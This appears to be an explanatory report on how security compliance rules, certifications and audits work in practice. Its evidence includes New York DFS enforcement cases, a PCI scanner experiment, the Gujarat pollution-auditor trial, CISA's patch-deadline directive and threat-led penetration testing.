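Annual certification has often failed to show whether a financial firm had the safeguards it claimed. New York requires banks, insurers and mortgage lenders to use a second login factor and to certify every year that they follow the rules. Several firms certified even though the accounts that attackers later entered had no second factor. Outside checks did little better in the card industry. Researchers built an online shop full of security holes, and all six scanning services they tried certified it with serious holes still open. It is harder to say whether the rules reduced breaches, because the evidence from New York consists of cases where the regulator caught a firm breaking them.

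### What New York's regulation requires

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will also run the state's AI law, licenses banks, insurers, mortgage companies and cryptocurrency businesses. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, took effect in March 2017. Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Penalizes Cruise Ship Operator* (2022) and DFS's own orders describe what a firm has to do:

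1. It carries out a risk assessment, much like the risk analysis that HIPAA requires. Its security programme and written policies have to follow from the assessment.
2. It puts specific controls in place. Anyone who reaches the internal network from outside needs a second login factor. The firm also has to limit who can open systems that hold customer data, and dispose of data it no longer needs.
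3. It tells DFS about a cybersecurity incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.
4. It files a yearly statement about its compliance and keeps the supporting records for five years.

The firm has to update the risk assessment when its situation changes. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the regulator gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a development that can require an update.

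New York's requirement for a second login factor is much more explicit than anything in the HIPAA Security Rule. A firm can skip it only if its chief information security officer approves, in writing, another control that is reasonably equivalent or more secure. New York's experience therefore gives some idea of what happens when a rule names a specific control.

Until 2023, the only statement a firm could file was a certification that it complied. Data Protection Report (2021), a legal blog, notes that DFS told firms not to certify if they fell short of any requirement that applied to them. A firm with one unprotected system therefore had to either file nothing, which might attract the regulator's attention, or file an inaccurate certification.

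The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) gave firms an alternative to certifying compliance. By April 15 each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge in writing that it did not. A certification must rest on enough data and documents to demonstrate compliance. Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, says the acknowledgment must identify every section the firm failed to meet and describe the failure. It must also give a timetable for fixing the problem or confirm that the firm has already fixed it. The firm's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer both sign whichever statement it files.

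Because the chief executive and the security chief both sign the certification, the chief executive will find it harder to claim later that nobody mentioned a problem. The security chief also gains some leverage, and after a year of asking for money to finish installing a second login factor, can refuse to sign until the money arrives. The word "materially" weakens the certification because it lets the firm judge whether a gap matters. A firm may judge one unprotected mailbox immaterial even though a thief could read everything in it.

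The law firm Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements* lists further requirements for the largest firms, including independent audits of the security programme, monitoring of staff with privileged access, and software that looks for unusual activity. A firm's internal auditors can do the audits if they are free to reach their own conclusions. The last new duties, a second login factor for all access and an inventory of the firm's systems, took effect on November 1, 2025, according to ComplianceForge, which sells compliance products. It is too early to judge these changes by results, because the breaches in the cases below all date from 2023 or earlier.

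### Breaches at firms that had certified compliance

National Securities Corporation, a licensed insurer, certified that it had complied in 2018. DFS called the certification false because the company had not finished installing a second login factor, according to a summary on JD Supra. Intruders got into the systems of the company and an affiliate four times between 2018 and 2020, probably through phishing. One intrusion was discovered in September 2019, after human resources received an email, apparently from an employee, asking to change the bank account for their salary. The HR representative phoned the employee and learned that the request was fake (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2021). National Securities told other state and federal regulators about all four incidents but told DFS about only two, according to Clifford Chance (2021). It paid $3 million.

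Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender, had a second login factor, but an employee overrode it and let an intruder in, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. The lender certified its compliance for 2019 without having properly investigated the breach, which happened in March of that year. DFS discovered the breach in July 2020 during a routine examination, according to Willkie's *New York State Department of Financial Services imposes $1.5 million penalty* (2021). Regulation Tomorrow reports that the lender worked out which customers and states it had to notify only after DFS prompted it, 18 months after the breach. The lender also lacked a comprehensive risk assessment. DFS concluded that the failure to investigate undermined the accuracy of the certificate.

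The cruise company Carnival came under the regulation because it sold travel insurance in New York. Its chief information security officer certified compliance for 2018, 2019 and 2020. During that time, intruders got into 124 employees' email accounts, which lacked multi-factor authentication, and used them to send phishing emails to other staff. The accounts held passport and driver's licence numbers. Carnival learned of the intrusion in May 2019 but did not tell DFS until April 2020, because its incident response plan did not mention the duty to do so. Three more incidents followed by March 2021. Two of the four were ransomware attacks (Insurance Journal, *Carnival Cruise Pays $5M, Gives Up Insurance Licenses in New York*, 2022).

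Carnival paid DFS $5 million and surrendered its New York insurance licences. The day before, it had settled with 45 states for a combined $1.25 million over how slowly it notified victims. Clifford Chance counted the DFS penalty as the fourth fine under a regulation that was then more than five years old.

The vision insurer EyeMed certified compliance for each year from 2017 to 2020. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of EyeMed Vision Care LLC* (2022), nine employees were meanwhile using the same weak password to log in to a shared mailbox for enrolling customers. In June 2020 an intruder got in, probably by phishing, and for a week could read emails and attachments going back six years. EyeMed noticed when the intruder began sending phishing emails to the addresses in the mailbox.

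The regulation had required a second login factor since March 1, 2018. EyeMed moved to a new email system that December and certified compliance in February 2019 and February 2020, but it didn't start adding the second factor until March 2020. It finished adding it for all users in September 2020, more than two months after the intrusion.

EyeMed had also paid outside firms for regular audits of its IT controls. None of the audits addressed the risks to the customer data in that mailbox, and DFS found that they did not amount to the risk assessment the regulation requires. EyeMed maintained that it had certified in good faith. That is believable for the early years, since a firm that commissions regular audits might easily think it has assessed its risks. It is harder to believe for the last certificate, which EyeMed filed six months after reporting the breach to DFS, still without an adequate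 risk assessment.

EyeMed paid $4.5 million, which it could not recover from an insurer or deduct from its taxes. It also had to complete a proper risk assessment within 180 days and send DFS the results and a plan to address them. This requirement may have been more useful than the fine, because it gave the regulator an actual assessment after four years in which EyeMed had only certified that one existed.

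### The cases of November 2026

In November 2026, DFS fined the mortgage companies Mr. Cooper and Rocket Mortgage, which had bought Mr. Cooper the year before. In 2023, attackers had phoned Mr. Cooper's IT help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords (LaMantia, 2026, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*). The breach exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without a comprehensive risk assessment and had not met the requirements for a second login factor (Insurance Journal, 2026, *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations*). Mr. Cooper's penalty was $4.75 million, or about 32 cents for each person affected.

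Rocket paid $2 million. Intruders got into its employees' email accounts in six incidents between December 2019 and August 2021, and DFS learned of them only when its examiners visited in October 2021. Insurance Journal puts the number of late reports at seven, some more than a year late. The violations described in these sources do not include a false certification at either company, although the regulation required both to file a certification every year.

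In three of the six Rocket incidents that LaMantia describes, a software migration had left the accounts without a second login factor. In the other three, the accounts had one, but the employee approved the login request that the intruder had triggered. A physical security key, which RAND lists at SL2, would probably have prevented those three, because the intruder would have needed the key itself. Six incidents at one company are too few to measure how well a second factor works, and they leave out every attempt that it stopped. But they show that a firm can satisfy a rule requiring "a second factor" with a version that fails if an employee approves an intruder's request.

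### How much the New York cases prove

Email accounts without a second login factor come up repeatedly in these cases. The law firm Pillsbury describes the same gap at Healthplex, where an attacker phished one employee and gained access to the health and other private data of tens of thousands of people. Healthplex also had no email retention policy, so there were more emails to steal.

The regulation specifically required multi-factor authentication, so DFS could prove a violation just by showing that the second factor was missing. But firms still overlooked some systems that needed it, as Change Healthcare did. The system inventory that New York has required since November 2025 is more likely to help with that than another signed certification.

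Cases like these are a poor guide to how many firms certify falsely, because DFS usually found the violations as a result of a breach. The record omits firms that certified falsely but weren't attacked, as well as firms that kept an intruder out with a second login factor they installed because of the regulation. Among 1,000 firms, DFS would issue ten orders if 20 certified falsely and it caught half of them, or if 500 certified falsely and it caught one in fifty. Yet 98% of the certificates would be true in the first case and only 50% in the second.

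Routine examinations partly solve the problem of relying on breach reports, since they uncovered the breaches at Residential Mortgage Services and Rocket without one. HIPAA's audits, which stopped after 2017, offered nothing similar. Examinations can also deter poor security at firms that have not had a breach. But Rocket paid its fine five years after the examiners' visit, which delayed any warning to other firms.

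Testing whether Part 500 reduced breaches would require comparing the firms it covers with similar firms elsewhere, before and after 2017. Like the state notification laws, the regulation may also have improved security at firms' operations elsewhere and increased the share of breaches that were recorded, and both effects would make the comparison less reliable.

The cases give little evidence of whether the certificate itself deters violations. DFS imposed one lump sum on EyeMed for seven violations, so the order doesn't show how much of the penalty was for the four improper certificates. The order penalised only the company. Order Express, a Chicago money-services business, paid $250,000 for violations that came to light after a ransomware attack in 2022, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*. A small firm might decide to risk a penalty of that size rather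 than pay for a proper security programme.

### The card industry's own standard

The card industry protects card numbers mainly by contract. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council that publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Its 12 requirements are divided into 79 more detailed ones, ranging from network security to staff policies. A shop must show the bank that handles its card payments that it complies, or it can lose its account. Losing the account would usually force an online shop to close, so the threat is at least as serious as a fine.

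How a shop proves its compliance depends on its size. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, explain that a shop with more than 6 million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit, in which an approved assessor inspects its systems and interviews its staff. Some shops with 1 to 6 million transactions need one too. Smaller shops fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a quarterly remote scan by an approved company. Most online shops are small, so they face only these checks.

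Rahaman and colleagues examined all 340 multiple-choice questions in the longest questionnaire for shops and found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31, or 9 percent. Most of the rest concern company policies and what the shop's software can do. The researchers also found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully. The card brands may fine a shop found to have broken the rules, but usually only after a breach.

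Large companies with certificates have had breaches as well, including Target in 2013.

### Testing the scanners with a flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues tested the remote scans by building a working online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws. For example, the shop used an expired security certificate, left its database open to the internet, and had login pages that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Remote scans could not have detected six of the flaws, which concerned how the shop stored data, such as keeping the security codes of customers' cards. Under the council's rules, the shop had to fix 26 of the other 29 to pass.

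The researchers ordered scans from six services, four of which the council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the service required and asked for another, until the service certified the shop. The table shows how many of the 29 detectable flaws each service found and how many remained when it issued the certificate.

| Service | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found | Flaws left at certification |
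|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even the best one, Scanner 2, missed both SQL injection flaws and the shop's use of an unencrypted connection to send sensitive information. The rules required the shop to fix all seven flaws that Scanner 2 left in place.

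Some services issued the certificate despite finding a serious flaw. All six detected that the database was open to the internet, which should have meant an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers close it. The paper's detailed results show that five of the six breached the council's scanning guidelines by ignoring flaws in this way, although its abstract gives the number as six.

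The other failures had more to do with the difficulty of finding flaws than with leniency. Scanners 1 and 4 each sent the shop about 147,000 requests over more than three hours, so they were at least testing for holes such as SQL injection. Four general website scanners, which don't issue certificates, also missed most of the flaws in the shop's own code. A remote scanner has to infer how a website works from its replies, and a planted flaw on one page is easy to miss. Scanner 2 also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to satisfy it.

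Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's technology and gave the same results for a sixth of the price. Shops also have little reason to choose a stricter service, because they lose time and money when they fail a scan, and a bank that accepts certificates from all approved services does not reward them for choosing a stricter one.

Six services are a small sample. The council had approved 97 companies at the time, and the four in the experiment used only three scanning systems. But the researchers chose approved services that seemed reputable, so they are unlikely to have picked the worst. They ran the tests in 2019, and the council has since published a new version of the standard, so today's scanners may do better.

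The council forwarded the findings to the companies that test scanning services on its behalf. It also told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes services after customers complain. Complaints are a poor way to find lenient scanners, because a shop that passes too easily has little reason to complain and may not know that the scan missed anything.

### Flaws on real shopping sites

Rahaman and colleagues then examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They used 17 checks that would not disrupt a working shop, so they could not try SQL injection, for instance. Of the sites, 1,031 (86 percent) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. Only 68 passed every check.

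The 86 percent figure overstates how easy the sites would have been to rob. The most common flaw, on 63 percent of the sites, was a missing check on code that the site loads from other companies. This flaw exposes customers only if a criminal first tampers with that code. The flaws the researchers rated high severity, such as outdated remote-access software, appeared on at most 334 sites, or 28 percent. The researchers also assumed, without checking, that the sites had passed their quarterly scans, because banks require it. Some sites may have had no valid certificate, in which case the banks were at fault as well as the scanners.

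Even 28 percent would be a lot when every site is supposed to pass a scan four times a year. Some of the sites in the study came from the top and bottom of a list of the million most popular websites. Of the 105 from the bottom, 27 left their database open to the internet, while none of the 288 from the top did. The popular sites were more likely to be large enough to need an on-site audit, but they could also afford better engineers, and the study can't separate the two effects. It also measured flaws, so it doesn't show how many of these sites later lost card data.

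### Audits and disclosure at listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides better evidence on outside auditors who do more than scan a website. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its accounts and the controls behind them, much as New York now requires two signatures on a firm's security. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test those controls and publish an opinion on them.

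In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham found that auditors had detected about three quarters of the control weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed, usually by testing the controls. That share probably overstates the auditors' contribution, because companies often fix the weaknesses they find themselves, which are then not counted. Still, the auditors found many problems that management had not found before signing.

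Unlike a card-industry scanner, these auditors work inside the company, with access to its staff and records. But they examine only controls over financial reporting, so they would test who can log in to the accounting system and might never look at a mailbox like EyeMed's.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, addressed security more directly in a 2023 rule that relied on disclosure. The rule required a company to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material to investors, and to describe in its annual report how it manages cybersecurity risks. It did not prescribe controls or require an auditor to check the description. In the first months, some companies used the new filing for incidents they had not judged material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to announce those separately so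 that investors could tell which incidents were serious. Researchers studied the state notification laws by comparing early and late adopters, but they can't do that for the SEC rule because all listed companies came under it within about six months.

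## When do security rules change practice, and when do they produce paperwork?

Rules change practice most reliably when they require a result that outsiders can see, such as a repaired server, and an outsider checks it. In an experiment in India, auditors whose clients could no longer choose or pay them were 80 percent less likely to pass an illegal pollution reading as legal, and the plants then polluted less. US federal agencies that must repair certain software flaws by a fixed date do so on time 63 percent more often than other organisations, though they still often miss the date. A firm required only to have a policy or a plan will usually write one, but whether it changes anything else depends on the firm.

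### How a rule turns into documents

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained this pattern in 1977, before most computer security rules existed. They argued that organisations adopt the offices and procedures that people around them regard as proper, because looking proper brings in money and keeps critics away. Following every procedure to the letter would get in the way of the work, so the organisation lets its daily practice differ from its procedures. A school, for instance, checks its teachers' certificates carefully but seldom looks at what they do in class. This can happen without anyone lying, because the certificates are real and everyone assumes in good faith that the lessons are fine.

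Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law in 1992. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment but left employers a lot of room to decide what complying meant. Using a survey of 346 American organisations, Edelman traced how they set up equal opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which came to count as compliance in themselves. The risk of symbolic compliance is greatest where a law is vague, regulates procedure more than outcomes and has weak enforcement. The HIPAA Security Rule has all three features, and Angst and colleagues drew on this tradition when they sorted hospitals into symbolic and substantive adopters. Offices set up for show can still change practice, because a security chief hired to please a regulator may turn out to be good at the job and hard to ignore.

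Security rules also produce paperwork because documents are quicker to check than practice. An auditor with one day at a firm with 400 servers can read its policy on installing security updates in twenty minutes, but has time to examine perhaps ten servers to see whether staff follow it. If 20 of the 400 servers lack the updates, a random sample of ten will miss all 20 about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6), and an intruder needs only one. The firm learns that auditors always notice a good policy document but usually miss a neglected server, which is roughly how health organisations came to do so much better at posting privacy notices than at analysing risks.

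According to *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), many organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the card industry's standard in September 2013, and its huge breach followed in November. Some organisations have rebuilt their networks so that fewer systems fall within an audit's scope. This can improve security if fewer machines then handle sensitive data, but it can also just move the problems to systems that auditors won't check.

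### When the standard itself is wrong

A firm can follow a standard perfectly and still be insecure because the standard has gaps. Stevens and colleagues looked for such gaps in three American standards, covering federal tax records, card payments and the electric grid. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, read the documents line by line and asked what could go wrong if an organisation did exactly what each line required and nothing more. They kept only the problems that every researcher who had read that standard agreed on.

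A study of three security standards found 148 problems. Some requirements would themselves expose data, and others were impossible to enforce as written. The rest left out a necessary step or were so vague that two careful readers could act on them differently. All three standards had badly defined time limits. For example, a hypothetical rule to review logs "periodically" would let a firm review them once a year.

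The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four people who work with these standards, including a co-author of the grid framework and a member of the card industry's standards council. The four had seen 36 of the problems cause security concerns in practice, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the same proportion may not hold for the other 99. But the four experts make their living from compliance, so they had some reason to understate the problems. The study doesn't show that any of the problems led to a breach, or that firms would be safer without the standards.

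All four experts had met auditors who read the standards this literally, as checklists, even though bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, insist that nobody should use their guidance that way. Auditors who work through a checklist are easy to train and hard to sue, and they tend to reach the same answer as each other. An auditor who exercises judgement may be more useful but will have to defend that judgement to an angry client.

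Errors also last longer in a standard than in software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can usually report it to the maker, who will fix it. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a compliance standard. Their findings had led to one change in the card standard by the time they published.

### When the firm pays its own auditor

Card-industry scanning firms certified a shop with many security holes, and shops had little reason to look for a stricter firm. A more serious accusation came in March 2026, when an anonymous author alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that Delve, a startup selling compliance software, fabricated the evidence behind its clients' security certificates. The clients wanted SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a supplier's security controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security.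 Big customers often ask for one or the other before they trust a supplier with data. According to the post, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and had audit firms sign them with little or no checking.

Delve disputes this and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard industry templates, Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* for the business magazine Inc. That explanation is possible, since auditors do reuse wording, and the accusations come from one anonymous person. Even if Delve is right, a customer who reads two such reports will struggle to tell which client is careful. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones facing lawsuits and regulators.

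We can't tell from one case how often paid auditors skew their findings, or whether changing who pays them would help. The best evidence on both questions comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's air and water, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

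*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a pollution audit system that had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The regulator barely read them. Industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

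The price of an audit helps explain why. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but travelling to a plant, taking the samples and analysing them cost an auditor about 26,000. An honest auditor therefore lost money on a typical job, while one who made up the numbers without visiting kept most of the fee. Plants could also choose their auditors, so a reputation for leniency attracted clients.

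Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. It differed from the old system in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges went back, unannounced, and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
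- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, 29 percent of audits reported a legal reading when a repeat measurement found an illegal one. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, where they would look ordinary. Under the new system the rate fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

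The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

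The experiment can't show which of the four changes was responsible for the results, because every reformed plant got all of them. Economic reasoning suggests that the changes depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee could still skip the fieldwork unless someone might repeat the readings. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of a repeat, an auditor who fakes ten visits has an 89 percent chance of at least one repeat (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). But repeats alone would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors with next year's contract. Illinois's AI law bans audit fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient if they want to be rehired.

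American listed companies pay their own financial auditors, yet Bedard and Graham found that those auditors caught about three quarters of the control weaknesses that remained unfixed. This may be because the auditors are themselves supervised. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an oversight board has decided who may audit listed companies, investigated audits and set fines. This is closer to Gujarat's repeat visits than to the card industry's system, in which the industry's council told researchers that it disciplines scanning firms after customers complain.

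The Gujarat result applies only partly to security rules, for two reasons. First, two chemists with the same equipment should get nearly the same pollution reading, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether security is "adequate." The approach therefore carries over best to narrow questions, such as whether every remote login requires a second factor, which a second tester can check by trying them. Second, the plants cleaned up partly because the regulator punished polluters, with penalties as severe as cutting off a plant's power, so honest reports alone might have changed nothing.

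### Deadlines for repairing known flaws

American federal agencies must follow a security rule that is unusually easy to check. In November 2021, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 to get agencies to urgently fix flaws that attackers were actively using (CISA, 2021). The directive created a public list of these flaws and set a deadline for civilian agencies to fix each one.

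CISA keeps its list short on purpose. Tens of thousands of new software flaws come to light every year, and attackers use fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a standard identifying number, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and a repair or other remedy exists. An agency that follows the list therefore spends its limited time on flaws that attackers are known to be trying to exploit. Most entries since the spring of 2022 have had a three-week deadline.

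An earlier directive had shown that outside scanning could work. From 2015 the Department of Homeland Security scanned agencies' internet-facing systems and gave them 30 days to fix any critical flaw it found. *Information Technology* (2020), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reports that agencies were fixing 87 percent of these flaws on time by 2017. The rate later fell, and officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown. Over four years agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws on time, or 69 percent.

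When the department relied on agencies' own reports, it didn't consistently check them, though it changed its procedures after GAO complained. In fiscal year 2018, it also finished only 61 of the 142 in-depth assessments it was supposed to carry out on the government's most important systems. Outside checks need staff, and an automated scan costs much less than a visit by experts.

CISA's own figures on the 2021 directive are impressive. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a CISA blog post by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that the share of listed flaws that federal agencies left open for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent. The share fell by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators, which use CISA's scanning service but don't have to obey the directive. Goldstein also told Congress, as The Record's *CISA* reports, that the exposure of internet-facing federal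 systems to listed flaws fell by 79 percent in a year, although the list had grown.

The agency was judging its own directive, which is reason for some caution, and Goldstein and colleagues don't give the two groups' starting points. If federal agencies began with a bigger backlog, they had more easy repairs to make. But an independent study, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), found a difference in the same direction. It used scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a firm that rates companies' security from the outside. Federal agencies fixed a 63 percent larger share of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, they fixed 54 percent in time, compared with 34 percent for the others.

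Size probably explains some of that gap, since Edwards also found that bigger organisations fix flaws faster, and a federal department is much bigger than the average organisation in the data. But the government sector as a whole, which includes states and towns, was among the slowest. Being a public body therefore doesn't explain the federal agencies' speed, and the directive's deadline is a good candidate for explaining it.

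SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress on the directive but faced no penalty for being late. When the directive came out, The Stack pointed out that agencies had needed two years to meet an earlier 45-day deadline. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that CISA could see which agencies were late. By 2023 it had a live view of flaws in 102 agencies, and the agencies knew they were being watched by someone in the same government. In a separate GAO review, 22 of 23 agencies also reported that the federal monitoring programme had helped them reduce their exposure to known flaws. A private company that doesn't answer to the federal government might not respond as well to being watched.

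Even so, federal agencies had not fixed nearly half of the most urgent critical flaws in Edwards's comparison when the one-week deadline passed. These figures also don't measure intrusions. Fixing a flaw that attackers are using must have some value, but an agency that fixes it on day 20 may have been breached on day 3.

Outside the federal government, organisations have been getting worse at fixing flaws. Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, which CyberScoop summarises, found that they fully fixed 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

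### Requiring a second login factor

New York's regulation specified a second login factor, but several firms still left accounts without one. Federal agencies were also slow to adopt smart cards. A 2004 presidential directive called for standard identity cards for access to federal buildings and computers, but in early 2015 only 42 percent of civilian agencies' users logged in with a card or an equally strong method. The government then discovered that hackers had used a contractor's stolen password to reach the background-check files of more than 21 million people.

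The White House gave agencies 30 days to tighten their basic security and tracked their progress. By the end of July 2015, it reported that the use of strong logins had risen from 42 to 72 percent. The requirement to use them was already eleven years old, but after a humiliating theft, senior officials now wanted the number by a set date.

Europe has made a second factor compulsory for most electronic payments, with exemptions for small sums and other low-risk cases. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party to the payment was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Cross-border payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the rule can't explain the whole difference. Under Europe's rule, unlike New York's, the bank's own system can refuse a payment that arrives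 without the second factor, and nobody has to certify compliance at the end of the year.

Google did something similar voluntarily. It switched on a second login step for more than 150 million users and said in early 2022 that break-ins to those accounts had fallen by half. That is a large effect, but the second step can still fail if an employee approves an intruder's login request, as happened in the breach at Residential Mortgage Services.

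### Hiring attackers

A threat-led penetration test checks whether a skilled intruder can get to something that matters, rather than whether a bank has each item on a list. The Bank of England started the first big scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo these tests, normally at least once every three years.

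The schemes differ in detail, but a test runs roughly like this:

1. The firm and its regulator agree on which services the test will target, such as payments. Only a handful of people at the firm know that it is coming. The staff who defend the network don't.
2. A specialist company studies the firm as an attacker would. It works out who might want to break in and how they usually operate, and writes scenarios.
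3. A team of hired hackers acts out the scenarios on the firm's live systems. Under DORA this phase lasts at least twelve weeks. If the hackers get stuck, the insiders may give them a leg up, such as a working login, so that the test still covers what happens after a break-in.
4. The hackers and the defenders go through the attack together, step by step. The firm then writes a plan to fix what went wrong, which its regulator can follow up.

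Testing live systems is risky, because a mistake could interrupt real payments, and it is expensive enough that regulators use it only for important firms. Its great advantage is that a firm can't improve its results by writing a better policy.

The Bank of England publishes summaries of the test results without naming firms. Testers repeatedly find weak passwords, carelessly stored login details, poorly configured or outdated systems, employees who fall for convincing messages, and monitoring that misses intruders or notices them late. These weaknesses are surprisingly ordinary for large, closely supervised firms that have had security programmes for years.

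That is strong evidence that the tests find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they make banks safer, since the summaries don't follow the same firm from one test to the next or compare its breaches with those of untested firms. The testers also still have some conflict of interest, because the bank usually hires them. DORA allows some firms to use their own staff for two tests out of three, though the largest banks must use outsiders. But the regulator's involvement from the start makes a lenient test harder to arrange, and testers can show exactly how far they got.

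### Security plans and notification together

So far, rules that are easy to observe have produced better results, which raises the question of whether requiring a security plan does any good. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), by the law professor David Thaw, compares two kinds of American law. Laws such as HIPAA require an organisation to assess its risks and write its own security programme, while breach notification laws apply only after it loses data. Thaw concluded from publicly reported breaches and interviews with chief security officers that the two kinds of law worked better together than either did alone.

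Combining a planning duty with a notification duty makes sense. A planning duty alone can produce a plan that nobody uses. A notification duty alone gives a firm something to fear but little guidance on how to avoid it, and it can push spending towards whatever exempts the firm from notifying, above all encryption. A firm under both duties has a reason to want its plan to work. But Thaw's counts depend on breaches that became public, so they share the weakness of the other breach studies. Organisations under HIPAA and the banking laws also differ from the rest in many ways besides regulation. The finding is best taken as modest support for a mechanism that is plausible on other grounds.

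### What the better rules have in common

The rules with the best results require something that can be checked on a given day, such as whether a server has been patched or whether hackers hired by a bank to test its security reached the payment system. Such rules leave little room for the template documents that satisfied many auditors elsewhere. Being specific isn't enough, though. New York's rule requiring a second login factor was specific, but the regulator often learned that the factor was missing only after a thief had discovered the gap.

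Someone therefore has to check compliance before a disaster happens, and the firm shouldn't be able to choose a more lenient inspector. The card industry had a clear pass mark and a heavy penalty for failing, but it let shops choose their own scanner. In the federal case, CISA did the scanning itself. The Gujarat case shows that private auditors can do the job too, provided that the client neither selects nor pays them and that someone rechecks a sample of their work. The case for independent auditing deserves more weight than the rest of the argument because a randomised experiment supports it.

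The evidence on penalties is more mixed. Gujarat's plants faced closure, while federal agencies faced only an awkward phone call. Rules probably need some consequence, but its likelihood seems to matter more than its size. A 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine and a 50 percent chance of a $100,000 fine both cost a firm $50,000 on average, but managers are more likely to plan for the second. This is a guess about how managers think, and none of these studies tested it directly.

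### The case against specific rules

Specific rules can go out of date, as password rules did. For years, security standards required people to change their passwords every few months. Research then suggested that people respond by choosing weak passwords and altering a digit, and in 2017 NIST advised against routine changes. The card industry's standard still required a change every 90 days until a new version relaxed the rule in 2022, so for about five years a shop that followed NIST's advice was breaking its contract.

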